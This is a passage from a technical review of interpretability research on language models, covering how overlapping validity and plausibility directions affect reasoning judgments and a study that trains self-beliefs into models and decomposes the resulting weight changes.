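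The overlap between the validity and plausibility directions affects behaviour. Steering with either direction changed judgments of the other property. The content effect measures how much plausibility distorts judgments of validity, from 0 for no influence to 1 for complete control. Across 57 combinations of models and prompts, a 0.1 higher cosine between the directions was associated with a content effect about 0.056 higher.

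A model can keep two concepts apart even when their directions overlap. Writing out its reasoning reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 0.348 to 0.096, but across all the models the cosines were not significantly different with and without written reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues also subtracted the average activation in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task, and added 1.5 times the result to the model's activations while it judged arguments. This reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect to 0.072 and left its accuracy almost unchanged. A high cosine between truth and preference would therefore show a risk that a model confuses the two, but would not prove that it does.

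### Splitting a trained belief into parts

Another way to separate belief from valence is to train both into a model and split the resulting change into components. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three negative beliefs about oneself (worthless, unlovable and incapable) and their positive opposites. For each of the six beliefs, they trained a model on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Almost none of the reactions named the belief.

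The test used new situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. In ten models, training raised the share of replies that matched the trained belief by 14 to 24 percentage points on kinds of questions that the training had not covered. Among replies with the trained valence, 46% to 52% matched the trained belief, compared with 33% by chance. A general shift in mood would not explain this, because it would raise the shares of all three beliefs with that valence equally.

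Wu and colleagues then split the change in the model's weights for each belief $b$ into three parts:

$$\Delta W_b=S+V_{\pm}+R_b$$

$S$ is common to all six beliefs, $V_{\pm}$ is the additional part for negative or positive beliefs, and $R_b$ is specific to one belief. Removing $R_b$ should make the trained belief less distinct from the other two of its valence. But removing any part of that size might do the same, so they also tried removing the specific part of another belief with the same valence. The figures show the trained belief's share of replies with its valence:

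| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full change | 51.1% | 50.5% | 49.8% |
| Own specific part removed | 44.8% | 43.4% | 46.5% |
| Specific part of another belief removed | 49.9% | 49.0% | 49.6% |

Removing the belief's own part had a larger effect in every model, though the result is less clear for Gemma. In Llama, about 77% of replies had the trained valence throughout, so the removal affected the particular belief but not the general positive or negative tendency. The removal eliminated only about a third of the trained belief's advantage over chance, perhaps partly because the researchers estimated the parts from two training runs and removed them from a third. This guards against overfitting but makes the match less exact.

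This design separates a belief from its valence, which a single cosine can't do. But it splits weights rather than activations, and "I am incapable" is an unfavourable judgment as well as a belief. It is also a belief only in the sense that the model shows a consistent pattern of responses. To test truth and preference more directly, researchers could train one set of models to accept neutral invented facts and another set to like certain tasks, then split the weights in the same way.

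The existing models could already help to separate truth from assent. Some were trained to believe they were incapable, and others to believe the opposite. Their overall accuracy was about the same when "I don't know" was not an option. When it was, the "incapable" models gave it 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the others did, on questions that both had answered correctly without it. The training seems to have changed the models' readiness to commit to an answer more than their knowledge. On these questions, a direction for assent should therefore give a lower readout in the "incapable" models, while a direction for truth should separate right from wrong answers as well as before.
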